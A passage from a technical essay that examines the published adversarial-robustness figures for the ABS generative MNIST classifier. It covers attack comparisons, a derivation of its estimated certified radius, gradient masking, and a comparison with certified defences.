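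The mix-up matters because Maini and colleagues did test their own networks at 2.0. One trained against l2 attacks kept 69.2% accuracy there, on the first 1,000 test images and with ten random restarts for most attacks. The reported figures imply only that ABS's accuracy at that radius was between 50% and 80%, so it may have been better or worse than this network, but a reader of the table would conclude that ABS was 11 points better.

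The first version of the ABS paper has results near 2.0, though in different units. Schott and colleagues divided distances by the number of pixels and used an l2 threshold of 0.005. If the threshold is the average squared change per pixel, the radius is √(0.005 × 784), or about 1.98. That reading fits the later results, since it converts the first version's median distance for ABS under Latent Descent from 0.007 to 2.34.

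At this radius of about 2.0, ABS without rounding kept 76% accuracy under Latent Descent and 82% under the Boundary attack. These numbers do not belong in the table because both the model and the set of attacks changed before the final version. For example, the early model included an extra network that adjusted the digits' scores.

### What happens when an attack is missing

An evaluation can depend heavily on one attack, as the results for Mądry and colleagues' network show. At l2 radius 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy under BIM, which uses its true gradients, but only 37% under the Boundary attack. For at least 51% of the images, BIM therefore failed to find an adversarial example that existed within this radius. Had Schott and colleagues tested the network only with BIM, it would have appeared more robust than ABS, whose combined figure is 80%.

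Maini and colleagues offer an explanation based on networks they trained themselves. In networks trained against l-infinity attacks, they found first-layer filters that act as thresholds, giving no output until a pixel is bright enough. Below the threshold, a small change to the pixel has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack can't detect that a larger change would matter. An attack that uses only the predicted labels can still make a change large enough to cross the threshold. Their own network of this type kept 90.3% accuracy at l-infinity 0.3 but only 13.6% at l2 radius 2.0.

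Maini and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks against several kinds of attack at once. Nearly all of these networks kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient attacks alone, and the Pointwise attack caused most of the further loss of accuracy.

Binary ABS had a similar history. In the first version of the paper, no attack reduced its accuracy below 94% at a radius of about 2.0. In the final version, its accuracy was 39% at the smaller radius of 1.5. The first version had no l2 results from gradient attacks on either form of ABS, whereas the final version included attacks with estimated gradients. Changes to the model may explain some of the 55-point drop, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it, especially since the radius was smaller. Plain ABS lost much less accuracy under the same change of attacks, going from 76% at about 2.0 to between 50% and 80%.

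### Results for l-infinity and l0

Binary ABS is much more robust than ABS to l-infinity changes. When attackers could shift every pixel by up to 0.3, Binary ABS kept 77% accuracy and ABS kept 8%. Binary ABS rounds pixel values, which removes most of these shifts. ABS receives them in full, and their l2 length can be more than three times the median adversarial distance for ABS.

The 8% accuracy was also much lower than in early tests. In the first version of the paper, the best attack on ABS without rounding was Latent Descent, which left it 61% accurate at l-infinity 0.3.

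Each form of ABS is therefore weak under at least one distance measure. An attacker who can choose between an l2 budget of 1.5 and an l-infinity budget of 0.3 reduces the accuracy of ABS to 8% or less and that of Binary ABS to 39% or less.

ABS and Binary ABS both did well when attackers could change only a few pixels, but by any amount. In the first version of the paper, Schott and colleagues allowed changes to 15 of the 784 pixels, about 2%. Under the Pointwise attack, ABS kept 79% accuracy and Binary ABS 77%. The plain network, which had no defence, kept 31%. Mądry and colleagues' network kept only 10%, so training against l-infinity changes had made it more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

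Maini and colleagues quote accuracies of 78% for ABS and 82% for Binary ABS when attacks may change at most 12 pixels. These figures match the September 2018 version of the paper by Schott and colleagues, who revised them for the final version. It is therefore uncertain which of the two models is more accurate, but both were far more accurate than the other networks in the early tests.

### How a single threshold can reverse a ranking

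Schott and colleagues warn that accuracy at a single radius can be misleading, because the same models may rank differently at a slightly different radius. A clear example in the first version of their paper compares Mądry and colleagues' network with a plain network that rounds its input. The comparison uses PGD, the attack that Mądry and colleagues trained against.

| | Mądry and colleagues' network | Plain network with rounding |
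|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at l-infinity 0.3 | 95% | 80% |
| Median adversarial distance | 0.373 | 0.435 |

At 0.3, the adversarially trained network leads by 15 points, but at 0.4 it has fallen below 50% while the network with rounding is still above 50%. This is roughly what one would expect, because adversarial training only prepared the first network for shifts of up to 0.3, whereas rounding removes shifts from black and white pixels until they reach 0.5. A threshold of 0.3, the value used in the training, gives the comparison most favourable to adversarial training.

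The ranking also reverses with l2 distance. On unaltered images, the plain network is more accurate than the nearest-neighbour classifier, with 99.1% against 94.3% in the first version. At radius 1.5, the nearest-neighbour classifier leads by 53% to 8%. The two curves cross somewhere between radius 0 and 1.5, but these figures don't show where.

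## How much of this robustness can be proved for ABS itself?

Attacks showed that the accuracy of ABS at an l2 radius of 1.5 is at most 80%, and a stronger attack could lower that figure. Schott and colleagues therefore derived, for each image, a length below which no change can alter the label. This length averages 0.690 over the MNIST test images. The derivation relies on a search that can fail, so the result is an estimate rather than a strict certificate. The true radius is probably much larger.

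### Deriving the radius

Let a be the distance from the image x to its reconstruction by the true digit's decoder, and let z be the latent vector that produces this reconstruction. Let d be the smallest distance from x to any image a rival digit's decoder can produce. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the pixel noise, and a digit's score is −(distance)²/(2σ²) − ½‖z‖² plus a constant.

An attacker now adds a change δ of length ε. The true digit's decoder can still produce its old reconstruction, which is now at most a + ε away. A new search might find a better one, but that would only raise the score. So the true digit's score has a lower limit:

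**ℓ_y(x + δ) ≥ −(a + ε)² / (2σ²) − ½‖z‖² + constant**

The same change can bring the image at most ε closer to the rival's reconstructions, so all of them remain at least d − ε away. The rival's latent penalty is at least zero. For any ε up to d, this gives an upper limit on the rival's score:

**ℓ_c(x + δ) ≤ −(d − ε)² / (2σ²) + constant**

The label is safe as long as the lower limit for the true digit exceeds the upper limit for the rival. The two are equal when

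**(d − ε)² − (a + ε)² = σ²‖z‖²**

The left-hand side factors into (d + a)(d − a − 2ε), and solving for ε gives the radius:

**ε = (d − a) / 2 − σ²‖z‖² / (2(d + a))**

This calculation has to be repeated for all nine rivals, and the smallest result counts. If it is negative, the radius is 0.

If a = 3 and d = 5, the radius without the latent term is (5 − 3) / 2 = 1.0. If σ² = 0.5 and ‖z‖² = 4, the latent term subtracts 0.125, which leaves a radius of 0.875.

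Schott and colleagues express the radius through the true digit's score, in equation 8 of the final version of their paper. Their two inequalities lead to

**ε = [ d² + 2σ²(ℓ_y(x) − constant) ] / (2(d + a))**

which becomes the formula above once the score is written out. The preprint's text of equation 8 appears to contain a misprint. The appendix also adds the constant a second time in the inequality for the true digit, although the score already includes it. Readers who want to use the formula can check it by its units, since every term in the numerator has to be a squared length.

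### Why the result is an estimate

The proof needs the smallest distance d that any latent vector can achieve, but ABS can only search for it. If the search misses the minimum, it overestimates d, and the resulting bound is too high. Suppose the search finds d = 5 in the example above, but the rival's decoder could have produced an image at distance 4.4. The correct bound is then (4.4 − 3) / 2 = 0.7, not the reported 1.0.

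A poor search for the true digit's best reconstruction can only make the radius smaller, not invalid, because any reconstruction by that digit's decoder gives a valid lower limit on the digit's score.

Finding d also differs slightly from the search ABS runs to classify an image. The upper limit on the rival's score ignores the latent penalty, so latent vectors far from zero count as much as those near it. But only about 12 of 8,000 random draws from an eight-dimensional standard normal distribution lie more than 5 units from zero, so gradient descent has to find any close match further out.

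The search should do well most of the time because it covers only eight numbers, the decoder's output changes smoothly with them, and thousands of random draws precede the descent. Schott and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds and give an error of ±0.005 on the mean. That error measures how much the search varies from run to run, so it would not reveal a reconstruction that all ten runs missed.

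Another gap is that the proof covers a classifier that always finds the highest score for every digit. On an altered image, the actual program might miss the good reconstruction for the true digit and mislabel the image, even inside a correctly computed radius.

A strict certificate would need a proof that no closer reconstruction exists. The solver of Tjeng and colleagues handles networks built from piecewise-linear parts, but the ABS decoders use exponential and sigmoid functions. Checking a grid of latent vectors would quickly become impractical. In eight dimensions, a grid from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.5 has about 816 million points, and a latent vector between them could still be 0.7 units from the nearest one. The proof would therefore also need a proven bound on how fast the decoder's output changes, and a way to handle latent vectors outside the grid.

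Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) face a similar problem in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. They prove that if a network stretches distances near an image by at most a factor L, and the classifier applied to its output tolerates changes up to ε, then the whole model tolerates changes up to ε/L. But their training enforces the limit L only at randomly sampled points, so they call the resulting robustness "empirical rather than certified". By the same standard, the ABS radius is an estimate of a lower bound.

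### The published values

| Model and distance | Estimated lower bound | Median adversarial distance, all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ABS, l2 | mean 0.690 | 2.3 |
| Binary ABS, l2 | mean 0.601 | 1.3 |
| ABS, l-infinity | median 0.06 | 0.23 |

A radius of 0.690 is too small to flip a single pixel from black to white.

Schott and colleagues chose the mean so that they could compare ABS with Hein and Andriushchenko's network, for which they cite a mean guarantee of 0.48 at 99% accuracy. The estimate for ABS is about 44% higher, but Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee is strict. Their network has a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, and they trained it with adversarial images in half of every batch.

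The Binary ABS value of 0.601 is harder to interpret, because the published derivation doesn't include the rounding step. Rounding removes small changes to black and white pixels, so on any image made only of such pixels, Binary ABS is safe up to an l2 radius of 0.5, whatever the decoders do. But rounding can double the length of a larger change, so a radius calculated for the rounded image could be twice the radius for the original. The derivation also leaves out the factors by which Binary ABS multiplies the digits' scores. Without knowing how the calculation treated rounding and these factors, one can't tell whether the value is too high or too low.

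The l-infinity bound is derived in the same way, but limits each pixel's change instead of the total length. It has no closed form, so Schott and colleagues search for the ε at which the two bounds on the scores are equal. The median of 0.06 is presumably for plain ABS, since this derivation also leaves out rounding.

The printed l-infinity derivation contains an error. If g is a pixel's reconstruction error, the attacker lowers the true digit's score most by moving the pixel a full ε away from the reconstruction, so the term should be −2ε|g| − ε². The printed term is g² or ε|g|, which is never negative and would mean that the attack cannot lower the true digit's score. The 0.06 figure is too high if the calculation used the printed expression, but is unaffected if this is only a misprint.

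### What a mean of 0.690 implies at radius 1.5

Schott and colleagues do not give the share of images whose estimated radius reaches 1.5, which would correspond to a certified accuracy. The mean does set a limit on it. Suppose a share p of the images have a radius of at least 1.5. These images alone add at least 1.5p to the mean, and no image has a negative radius, so

**1.5p ≤ 0.690, and hence p ≤ 46%**

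This is an application of Markov's inequality. ABS could reach 46% only if 46% of the images had a radius of exactly 1.5 and all the others had a radius of 0. If every image had a radius of 0.690, this proof would not certify any of them at 1.5. The published mean is therefore compatible with any share from 0% to 46%.

The same limit is 69% at radius 1.0 and 34.5% at radius 2.0. For Binary ABS at radius 1.5, the limit is 40%, which adds no information because attacks had already reduced accuracy at that radius to 39%.

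It is tempting to divide 2.3 by 0.690 and conclude that attacks needed changes 3.3 times as long as the proved ones. But 2.3 is a median and 0.690 is a mean, and the two can differ a lot for the same set of images. Some limits can still be worked out:

- The median estimated radius is at most 1.38. If half the images had a larger radius than that, the mean would exceed 0.690.
- The mean attack distance is at least 1.6, because 50% of the images survive up to 2.3 and another 30% survive up to 1.5.

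Attacks therefore needed a mean change at least 2.3 times as long as the mean estimated bound, and a median change at least 1.7 times as long as the median bound, so the gap isn't just a product of comparing different averages.

### Why the bound is probably loose

The proof assumes that δ moves the image directly away from the true digit's reconstruction, which raises that distance by the full ε, and also directly towards the rival's, which lowers that distance by the full ε. A single change can rarely do both, because the image would have to lie on the straight line between the two reconstructions. Schott and colleagues note that using a single δ for both limits might give a tighter bound.

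In the simplified attack example from the previous section, with reconstructions at right angles and at distances 3 and 6, the shortest change that flipped the label had length 2.01. The formula gives only (6 − 3) / 2 = 1.5.

The proof also includes the full latent penalty for the true digit but none for the rival. This can reduce the radius to zero for an image that ABS labels correctly, such as the carelessly written 9 from the explanation of the classifier. The decoder for 4 reconstructed that image more closely than the decoder for 9, so without the latent penalty for 4, d is smaller than a and the radius is 0.

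Nearest prototype classifiers, which are simpler than ABS, provide good evidence of how loose such a bound can be. They store a finite set of learned images, called prototypes, and give a new image the label of the closest one. ABS without the latent penalty works the same way, except that each decoder supplies infinitely many prototypes. These papers do not report this comparison, which is inferred from the formulas.

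For a nearest prototype classifier, let a be the distance from the input to the closest prototype of the true class, and d the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use only the triangle inequality to prove that the shortest adversarial change is at least (d − a) / 2 long. This generalises a result they credit to Saralajew and colleagues. The ABS formula is the same bound if its latent term is removed.

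### The hyperplane bound

With l2 distance, one can do better by also measuring the distance m between the two prototypes. All points equally far from both lie on a hyperplane, a flat boundary halfway between them. An image changes sides only if it crosses this boundary, and its distance from the boundary is

**(d² − a²) / (2m)**

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, derived a robustness bound from this formula. The triangle bound, (d − a) / 2, equals (d² − a²) / (2(d + a)), which is the hyperplane bound with m replaced by d + a, the largest value m can take. The hyperplane bound is therefore never worse, and the two are equal only when the image lies on the line between the prototypes.

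With a = 3 and d = 5, the triangle bound is 1.0 whatever the distance m between the prototypes. If the lines from the image to the two prototypes form a right angle, m is 5.83 and the hyperplane bound is 1.37. If m is 4, the hyperplane bound is 2.0.

A real classifier has many prototypes. To take the label of a rival prototype, an image must move closer to it than to every prototype of the true class, so it must cross every hyperplane that separates the rival from those prototypes. The distance to the furthest of these hyperplanes is a lower bound on how far the image must move for that rival, and the smallest such bound over all rivals is a lower bound for any change of label.

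The exact radius can also be computed, although it is intractable for most neural networks. The points closer to one rival prototype than to all prototypes of the true class form a region whose flat sides lie on hyperplanes. Wang and colleagues find the nearest point of this region by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with efficient solution methods, for each rival that the simpler bounds cannot rule out. In 100 such problems on MNIST, the nearest point lay on about 50 of some 7,600 hyperplanes, on average. The distance to a single hyperplane can therefore still understate the radius.

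Voráček and Hein applied all these methods to one MNIST classifier with 4,000 prototypes:

| Method | Mean l2 radius |
|---|---|
| Triangle bound | 0.39 |
| Hyperplane bound | 1.86 |
| Hyperplane bound with pixels kept between 0 and 1 | 1.96 |
| Exact radius | 1.99 |

The triangle bound gave a mean radius only a fifth of the true one, while the hyperplane bound came within 7%. Requiring pixels to stay between 0 and 1 closed most of the remaining gap. The ABS bound also omits this requirement. Exact calculation took about half a second per image. For about a third of the correctly labelled images, the hyperplane bound with pixel limits was already exact, so no quadratic program was needed.

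Voráček and Hein trained this classifier to have a large hyperplane bound, which may exaggerate the difference. Their other example, a prototype classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained with an objective based on the triangle bound, doesn't have this problem. Saralajew and colleagues proved an accuracy of 34.4% at radius 1.58. The exact calculation put its accuracy at 67.1%, so their proof missed nearly half of the images that were safe at that radius.

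The triangle bound is sometimes almost as strong as Voráček and Hein's best bound. For a classifier that compares images by l-infinity distance, they report mean radii against l-infinity changes of 0.3545 with the triangle bound and 0.3616 with their best bound.

Hein and Andriushchenko had also found that the size of the guaranteed radius depends heavily on the choice of proof. For four MNIST networks, they compared their guarantee, which uses a bound on how fast the scores can change near the image, with one that uses a bound over all possible images. On average, the global bound gave a radius 21% to 69% as large as the local one, depending on how they had trained the network.

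### How much would a better bound help ABS?

The fivefold difference in the table probably does not carry over to ABS. For a pair of prototypes, the triangle bound divided by the hyperplane bound is m / (d + a). A ratio of about one fifth suggests that the prototypes were often much closer to each other than to the image. ABS trains its decoders to reproduce images closely, so the distance from the image to the true digit's reconstruction should be small, and m should be a larger fraction of d + a. In the right-angle example with distances 3 and 5, the hyperplane bound is 37% larger than the triangle bound.

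The attack results also make a fivefold improvement unlikely. It would raise the mean radius of ABS to about 3.5, but attacks had already succeeded within a distance of 2.3 on half of the images.

A hyperplane bound for ABS is easy to write down for one fixed reconstruction by a rival decoder. Let D be the distance from the image to that reconstruction, z_c its latent vector, and m its distance from the true digit's reconstruction. The rival overtakes the true digit only if the change has a length of at least

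**[ D² − a² + σ²(‖z_c‖² − ‖z‖²) ] / (2m)**

This formula uses a single δ and includes the rival's own latent penalty, so it removes both of the losses described above. If the search were perfect, every image that ABS labels correctly with a clear lead would get a positive value against each rival reconstruction. For the carelessly written 9, the value against that 4 is at least 0.09, compared with 0 from the published formula.

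The bound is difficult to prove for ABS because it has to hold for every reconstruction a decoder can produce, and there are infinitely many. A classifier with a finite list of prototypes can check each one. For ABS, one would have to find the latent vector that minimizes the formula, and the closest reconstruction does not necessarily give the smallest radius. Suppose again that a = 3, and ignore the latent terms. A rival reconstruction at distance 5 from the image and 4 from the true digit's reconstruction gives a radius of 2.0. Another at distance 5.5, on the opposite side of the image from the true digit's reconstruction, gives only 1.25. A search for the smallest d would select the closer one, and using its hyperplane would overstate the radius.

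The triangle bound avoids this problem because it assumes the worst position for every reconstruction. It needs only the smallest distance d, which one search per rival can estimate. A hyperplane bound would need a search over a more complicated function of the latent vector, and a missed minimum would again make the radius too large. The method for exact radii doesn't carry over either, because it would require a separate quadratic program for each of infinitely many reconstructions.

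The problem would become finite if ABS used the same random latent vectors for every image and skipped the refinement steps. It would then have 80,000 fixed reconstructions, somewhat more than the number of MNIST training images. The latent penalties would only shift the hyperplanes, so the method of Wang and colleagues would still apply and could give exact radii. But this would be a different classifier, possibly less accurate, and its radii would not be a guarantee for ABS.

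## Can the 80% figure be trusted?

The true accuracy of ABS at an l2 radius of 1.5 is close to 80% only if the attacks found an adversarial example for nearly every image that has one within that radius. The main reason to doubt this is that ABS computes its scores by searching, so attackers have no ready-made gradient to use. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this "might give the model an unfair advantage".

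Athalye, Carlini and Wagner traced the apparent strength of seven earlier defences to gradient masking. Masking can be caused by randomness, by steps with no gradient, or by a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. ABS has both random choices and a long computation, and Binary ABS also rounds its input, which is a step with no gradient.

### The gradient of an ABS score

The gradient of ABS is easier to obtain than the search suggests. A digit's score is the highest value that any latent vector z achieves in

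**−‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ½‖z‖²**

At the best latent vector, z_y, a tiny change in z leaves the score almost unchanged, because otherwise a better vector would lie nearby. When a pixel changes slightly, the attacker can therefore ignore the resulting shift in z_y and count only the direct effect on the squared error:

**∇ℓ_y(x) = (G_y(z_y) − x) / σ²**

This follows from Danskin's theorem, which Maini and colleagues use to justify adversarial training. To make the rival digit c overtake the correct digit y, an attacker needs the gradient of the gap between their scores. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes x:

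**∇[ℓ_c(x) − ℓ_y(x)] = (G_c(z_c) − G_y(z_y)) / σ²**

The best direction for a small step is therefore from the correct digit's reconstruction towards the rival's, and a single ABS search provides both reconstructions. Latent Descent uses only the rival's, so in the earlier right-angle example it needed a change of length 2.25, when the shortest possible was 2.01.

An adaptive attack could use the formula as follows:

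1. Run the ABS search on the current image to get every digit's reconstruction.
2. Hold the latent vectors fixed and calculate, for each rival, the shortest change that would let it overtake the correct digit. With fixed latent vectors the boundary is flat, so this takes one line of arithmetic.
3. Apply the shortest of these changes.
4. Search again, because the correct digit's decoder may now have found a better reconstruction and regained the lead.
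5. Repeat until ABS makes an error, then look for a shorter change between that image and the original.

This is DeepFool with a calculated gradient instead of an estimated one. The formula is exact only if the search has reached the best latent vector. If Adam stops before then, the score also depends on the path the search took, and an attacker may benefit from differentiating through Adam's steps.

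Schott and colleagues approximated the same gradient numerically. In the final version of their paper, they changed one pixel at a time and measured the effect on the scores, after finding that random changes did no better. This gives a full gradient, but noise in the search can make it inaccurate. Suppose that brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises a digit's score by 0.005, while two searches on the same image give scores that differ by 0.01. The noise then hides the pixel's effect. A larger step makes the effect easier to detect but describes the gradient less accurately. Schott and colleagues repeated their attacks with several step sizes, which reduces this problem without removing it.

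### An attack that differentiates through the search

Chen and colleagues built an attack for classifiers that work by searching a generative model. It looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

**‖x − x′‖² + λ · max(0, lead of the correct digit over the rival)**

The first term keeps the change small and the second rewards an error, with λ setting the balance between them.

Differentiating through hundreds of search steps would take too much computation, and the gradient would probably vanish. Chen and colleagues therefore let the search finish, take five steps back from the best latent vector, and differentiate only through the short second descent to it. The attack also starts from two images, the original and one that the generative model can produce, and keeps whichever result is closer to the original.

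They compared it with Latent Descent on their own ABS models, which distinguish only 3s from 5s. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the table halves their distances to match the 0-to-1 scale.

| Length of latent vector | Mean l2 distance, Latent Descent | Mean l2 distance, Chen and colleagues' attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.08 | 2.43 | 21% |
| 16 | 2.83 | 2.07 | 27% |
| 32 | 2.67 | 1.95 | 27% |

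Latent Descent therefore overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by at least a quarter on these models. By the formula above, differentiating through a perfect search adds nothing for ABS, since the score barely responds to small shifts in the latent vector. The improvement could instead come from searches that stopped early, from the second starting image, or from the direction Latent Descent takes, but the comparison doesn't show which.

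ABS also became less robust as its latent vectors got longer. With 32 latent numbers, the decoder trained on 3s could reconstruct a 5 quite well, and vice versa, so a good reconstruction was weaker evidence of which digit the image showed. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising rare latent vectors, but saw no significant gain. The model that Schott and colleagues released uses 8 latent numbers, the most robust of the three settings.

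These experiments do not give a new accuracy for the released model, because Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy for only 100 images, and a two-digit classifier has one wrong class per image instead of nine. They describe the robustness of ABS as comparable to that of adversarial training.

### A test with a known answer

One way to judge a set of attacks is to run it on a classifier whose true robust accuracy is known. This check is possible for Schott and colleagues' attacks because they attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier as a baseline, and Voráček and Hein later computed the exact robust accuracy of such a classifier at the same radius.

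The two classifiers are almost certainly the same. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to learn, so anyone who stores the same training images and compares them by l2 distance gets the same predictions. Both papers report 96.9% accuracy on unaltered images.

| Attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier | Accuracy at l2 radius 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 91% |
| Transfer attacks | 90% |
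| Pointwise attack | 89% |
| One gradient step, estimated gradient | 79% |
| Boundary attack | 73% |
| BIM, estimated gradients | 62% |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 55% |
| All attacks combined | 53% |
| Exact robust accuracy | 52.1% |

At radius 1.5, the combined attacks gave an accuracy of 53%, within a percentage point of Voráček and Hein's exact figure of 52.1%. The median distances agree as well. The exact accuracy falls to 47.3% at radius 1.58, so the true median lies between 1.5 and 1.58, and the attacks gave a median of 1.5 after rounding. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the number of images that Schott and colleagues attacked is unknown. With 1,000 random images, the 53% would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

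This is good evidence that the attacks worked as intended and that Schott and colleagues ran them competently. If they had used only the Boundary attack, they would have overestimated this classifier's accuracy by 21 points.

It is much weaker evidence about ABS, because most of the attack's success came from DeepFool with estimated gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier suits that attack unusually well. The classifier's scores are plain distances computed without random search, so the gradient estimates contain little noise, and its decision boundaries consist of flat pieces, as DeepFool assumes. ABS has curved boundaries because its reconstructions change with the image, and its scores may vary from one search to the next.

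On ABS, DeepFool with estimated gradients did no better than the Boundary attack, and both left accuracy at 83%. ABS may have few adversarial examples within that radius, in which case two very different attacks should agree. But they would also agree if noise weakened DeepFool and the Boundary attack missed as many images as it did on the nearest-neighbour classifier, and then the true accuracy would be far below 80%. The calibration doesn't rule out either explanation.

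### Signs that the attacks were too weak

An attacker who knows how a classifier works should do at least as well as one who sees only its labels. If the better-informed attack does worse, it has probably missed some inputs that fool the classifier. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public benchmark of defences, uses this as a warning sign. For one network on its leaderboard, an attack that needs no gradients lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. Rerunning that attack with 30 random starts instead of one reduced the accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

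ABS shows a mild form of the same sign. The Boundary attack did slightly better against it than Latent Descent, by 2 points, even though Latent Descent uses all ten decoders and should have done better.

Latent Descent, the attack designed for this family of classifiers, failed almost completely against Binary ABS, leaving it 97% accurate at radius 1.5. DeepFool with estimated gradients reduced its accuracy to 41% at the same radius. Testing with Latent Descent alone would therefore have overestimated Binary ABS's accuracy by at least 56 points, so the fact that an attack is adaptive is little evidence that it is strong.

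Maini and colleagues also point out that Schott and colleagues did not restart their attacks from different random positions, except for the Pointwise attack in the tests that limit the number of changed pixels. In their own experiments, Maini and colleagues found that restarts made attacks succeed significantly more often, especially attacks that need no gradient. The Boundary attack, one of the two strongest on ABS, needs no gradient.

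Randomness in ABS can also bias the measured accuracy downwards. Near a decision boundary, the search might occasionally miss the correct digit's best reconstruction, causing ABS to mislabel an image it would normally get right. An attack that queries the classifier thousands of times can run into such an error, which is then counted as a successful attack. The effect is probably small, because the average estimated radius varied by only about 0.005 between random seeds.

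### Has anyone tested ABS independently?

Schott and colleagues invited others to attack the released model. Surviving years of such attempts is a reason for some trust in a defence, as with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Published mentions of ABS don't reliably show how hard anyone tried to break it. Maini and colleagues, for instance, include ABS in their comparison without testing it again. Rauber's reimplementation makes new attacks easier to write, but any attack that succeeds on it would need to be checked on the original model.

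*Controversial stimuli* provides independent evidence of a different kind. The researchers started with random noise and used numerically estimated gradients to adjust the image until ABS recognised one digit and a second classifier recognised another. When the second classifier was an ordinary network, people almost always thought the finished image looked like the digit ABS recognised. ABS kept its advantage when the researchers started from MNIST test images instead.

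To create such a disagreement, the optimisation has to fool at least one of the two classifiers, and it fools whichever is easier. It mostly fooled the ordinary network, which suggests that ABS was harder to fool. But this test compares the classifiers without limiting the distance from a real digit, so it doesn't measure accuracy at radius 1.5. It also relies on estimated gradients, the part of the original evaluation most open to doubt.

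### What happened to similar defences

The record of other defences gives little reason to trust designers' evaluations of their own work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports attacks on thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. All thirteen were much weaker than their designers had claimed, although several of the designers' teams had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different strategies, not at random, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

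A simple plausibility check gives reason to doubt one of these defences. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels, but earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to change which digit people see. Their test was also weak, because the attacker had no chance to respond to the defence. They took adversarial examples made for an undefended network, passed them through the defence, and checked that the network no longer made errors.

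Schott and colleagues' evaluation was much more thorough than that, but the median adversarial distance they found for Binary ABS, 36 changed pixels, is also above 25. Either the attacks missed smaller changes that would have fooled the model, or Binary ABS kept the original label on some images that people would have read differently.

The thirteen defences also included Li and colleagues' deep Bayes classifiers, which, like ABS, compare how well a generative model explains an image under each label. These classifiers failed, so a generative classifier isn't automatically robust. Their failure doesn't directly show that ABS is vulnerable, because deep Bayes, unlike ABS, relies on an encoder at test time.

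An unsuitable attack can overstate a defence's robustness, as Chen and colleagues' results for Defense-GAN show. Defense-GAN also searches a generative model before it classifies. The standard attack gets around this search by treating the reconstruction as if it were the input, which works well only when the generator can reproduce the input closely. With 8 latent numbers it can't, and the attack needed a mean l2 distance of 5.8 on the 0-to-1 scale. Chen and colleagues' attack needed only 2.9, so the standard attack had made the defence look twice as robust as it was.

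### Why a standard benchmark would exclude ABS

RobustBench began with three entry rules, which keep out defences that its standard attacks can't measure reliably. A classifier must

- have gradients that are generally not zero,
- give the same output every time for the same image, and
- make its prediction without running an optimisation loop.

ABS breaks the third rule because it runs a separate search for each digit. It also breaks the second unless it uses the same random latent vectors every time. Binary ABS breaks the first as well, since rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Croce and colleagues name Defense-GAN and deep Bayes as examples of defences that break the third rule, though deep Bayes is an odd example because it doesn't search.

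ABS would have had no place on the original leaderboards anyway, because they covered only photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

An excluded defence isn't necessarily weak. Croce and colleagues say that uncertified defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, but they concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard. They planned to relax the rules if someone developed a reliable standard test. Until then, such defences need attacks tailored to each case, which take a lot of work. The rules therefore also removed one of the easiest ways to discover a weakness in a classifier like ABS.

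### How far might the figure fall?

A rough estimate from the published numbers is that a better attack would lower accuracy at radius 1.5 to about 75%. On Chen and colleagues' models with 8 latent numbers, their attack needed changes 21% shorter than Latent Descent did. Latent Descent had a median distance of 2.7 on the released model, so the same improvement would reduce it to about 2.1. That is only 8% below the median of 2.3 that Schott and colleagues reached by combining all their attacks. If every distance shrank by 8%, accuracy at radius 1.5 would fall to the current accuracy at about 1.62, which is roughly 75% by linear interpolation between the reported points.

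This estimate applies a mean from one kind of model to a median from another, so it shows only the rough size of the drop. A larger drop would require a larger flaw in the original attacks. A new attack would have to shorten the typical change by about a third to bring ABS down to the nearest-neighbour classifier's 52.1%. If it halved the distances, as Chen and colleagues' attack did for Defense-GAN, ABS's accuracy under attack would be at most 50%.

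## What accuracy do certified methods prove on MNIST at the same radii?

Attacks left ABS with 80% accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.5. At the same radius, the certified accuracy of other MNIST classifiers reaches 83.3% with randomized smoothing, whose guarantee holds with high probability, and 75.5% with a nearest prototype classifier, whose guarantee is certain.

Such figures require training the classifier for certification. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) lists a standard network that correctly labels 99.0% of unaltered test images. At radius 1.58, which most papers on certified networks use, it is 45.4% accurate under PGD, but its certified accuracy is 0%.

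### Convex relaxation

Most networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. The kink at zero makes it hard to decide exactly whether any permitted change flips a label. Convex relaxation replaces each kink with something simpler. If t always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the unit's output satisfies

**max(0, t) ≤ output ≤ u(t − l) / (u − l)**

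These limits form a triangle that contains every output the unit can produce, and some that it can't. For a unit in the first layer, l and u are easy to find, because a change of length ε shifts the unit's input by at most ε times the length of its weight vector. The triangles then give ranges for the next layer, and the same steps repeat for each layer after that.

Finally, an optimiser minimises the correct digit's lead over each rival, letting every unit output any value in its triangle. The image is safe if the lead stays positive against all nine rivals. It may still be safe if the lead doesn't, because the relaxed network allows output combinations that the real one never produces.

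For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 plus one unit's output minus another's, and both units receive the same input t, which lies between −1 and 1. The outputs always cancel, so the lead is always 0.3. But the relaxation treats the units separately. At t = 0, it allows the first to output 0 and the second to output 0.5, which gives a lead of −0.2, so the method can't certify the prediction.

The convex adversarial polytope (CAP) method trains a network to keep this smallest relaxed lead positive. The training reduces the slack, but the resulting MNIST network correctly labels only 88.1% of unaltered images.

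### Lipschitz bounds

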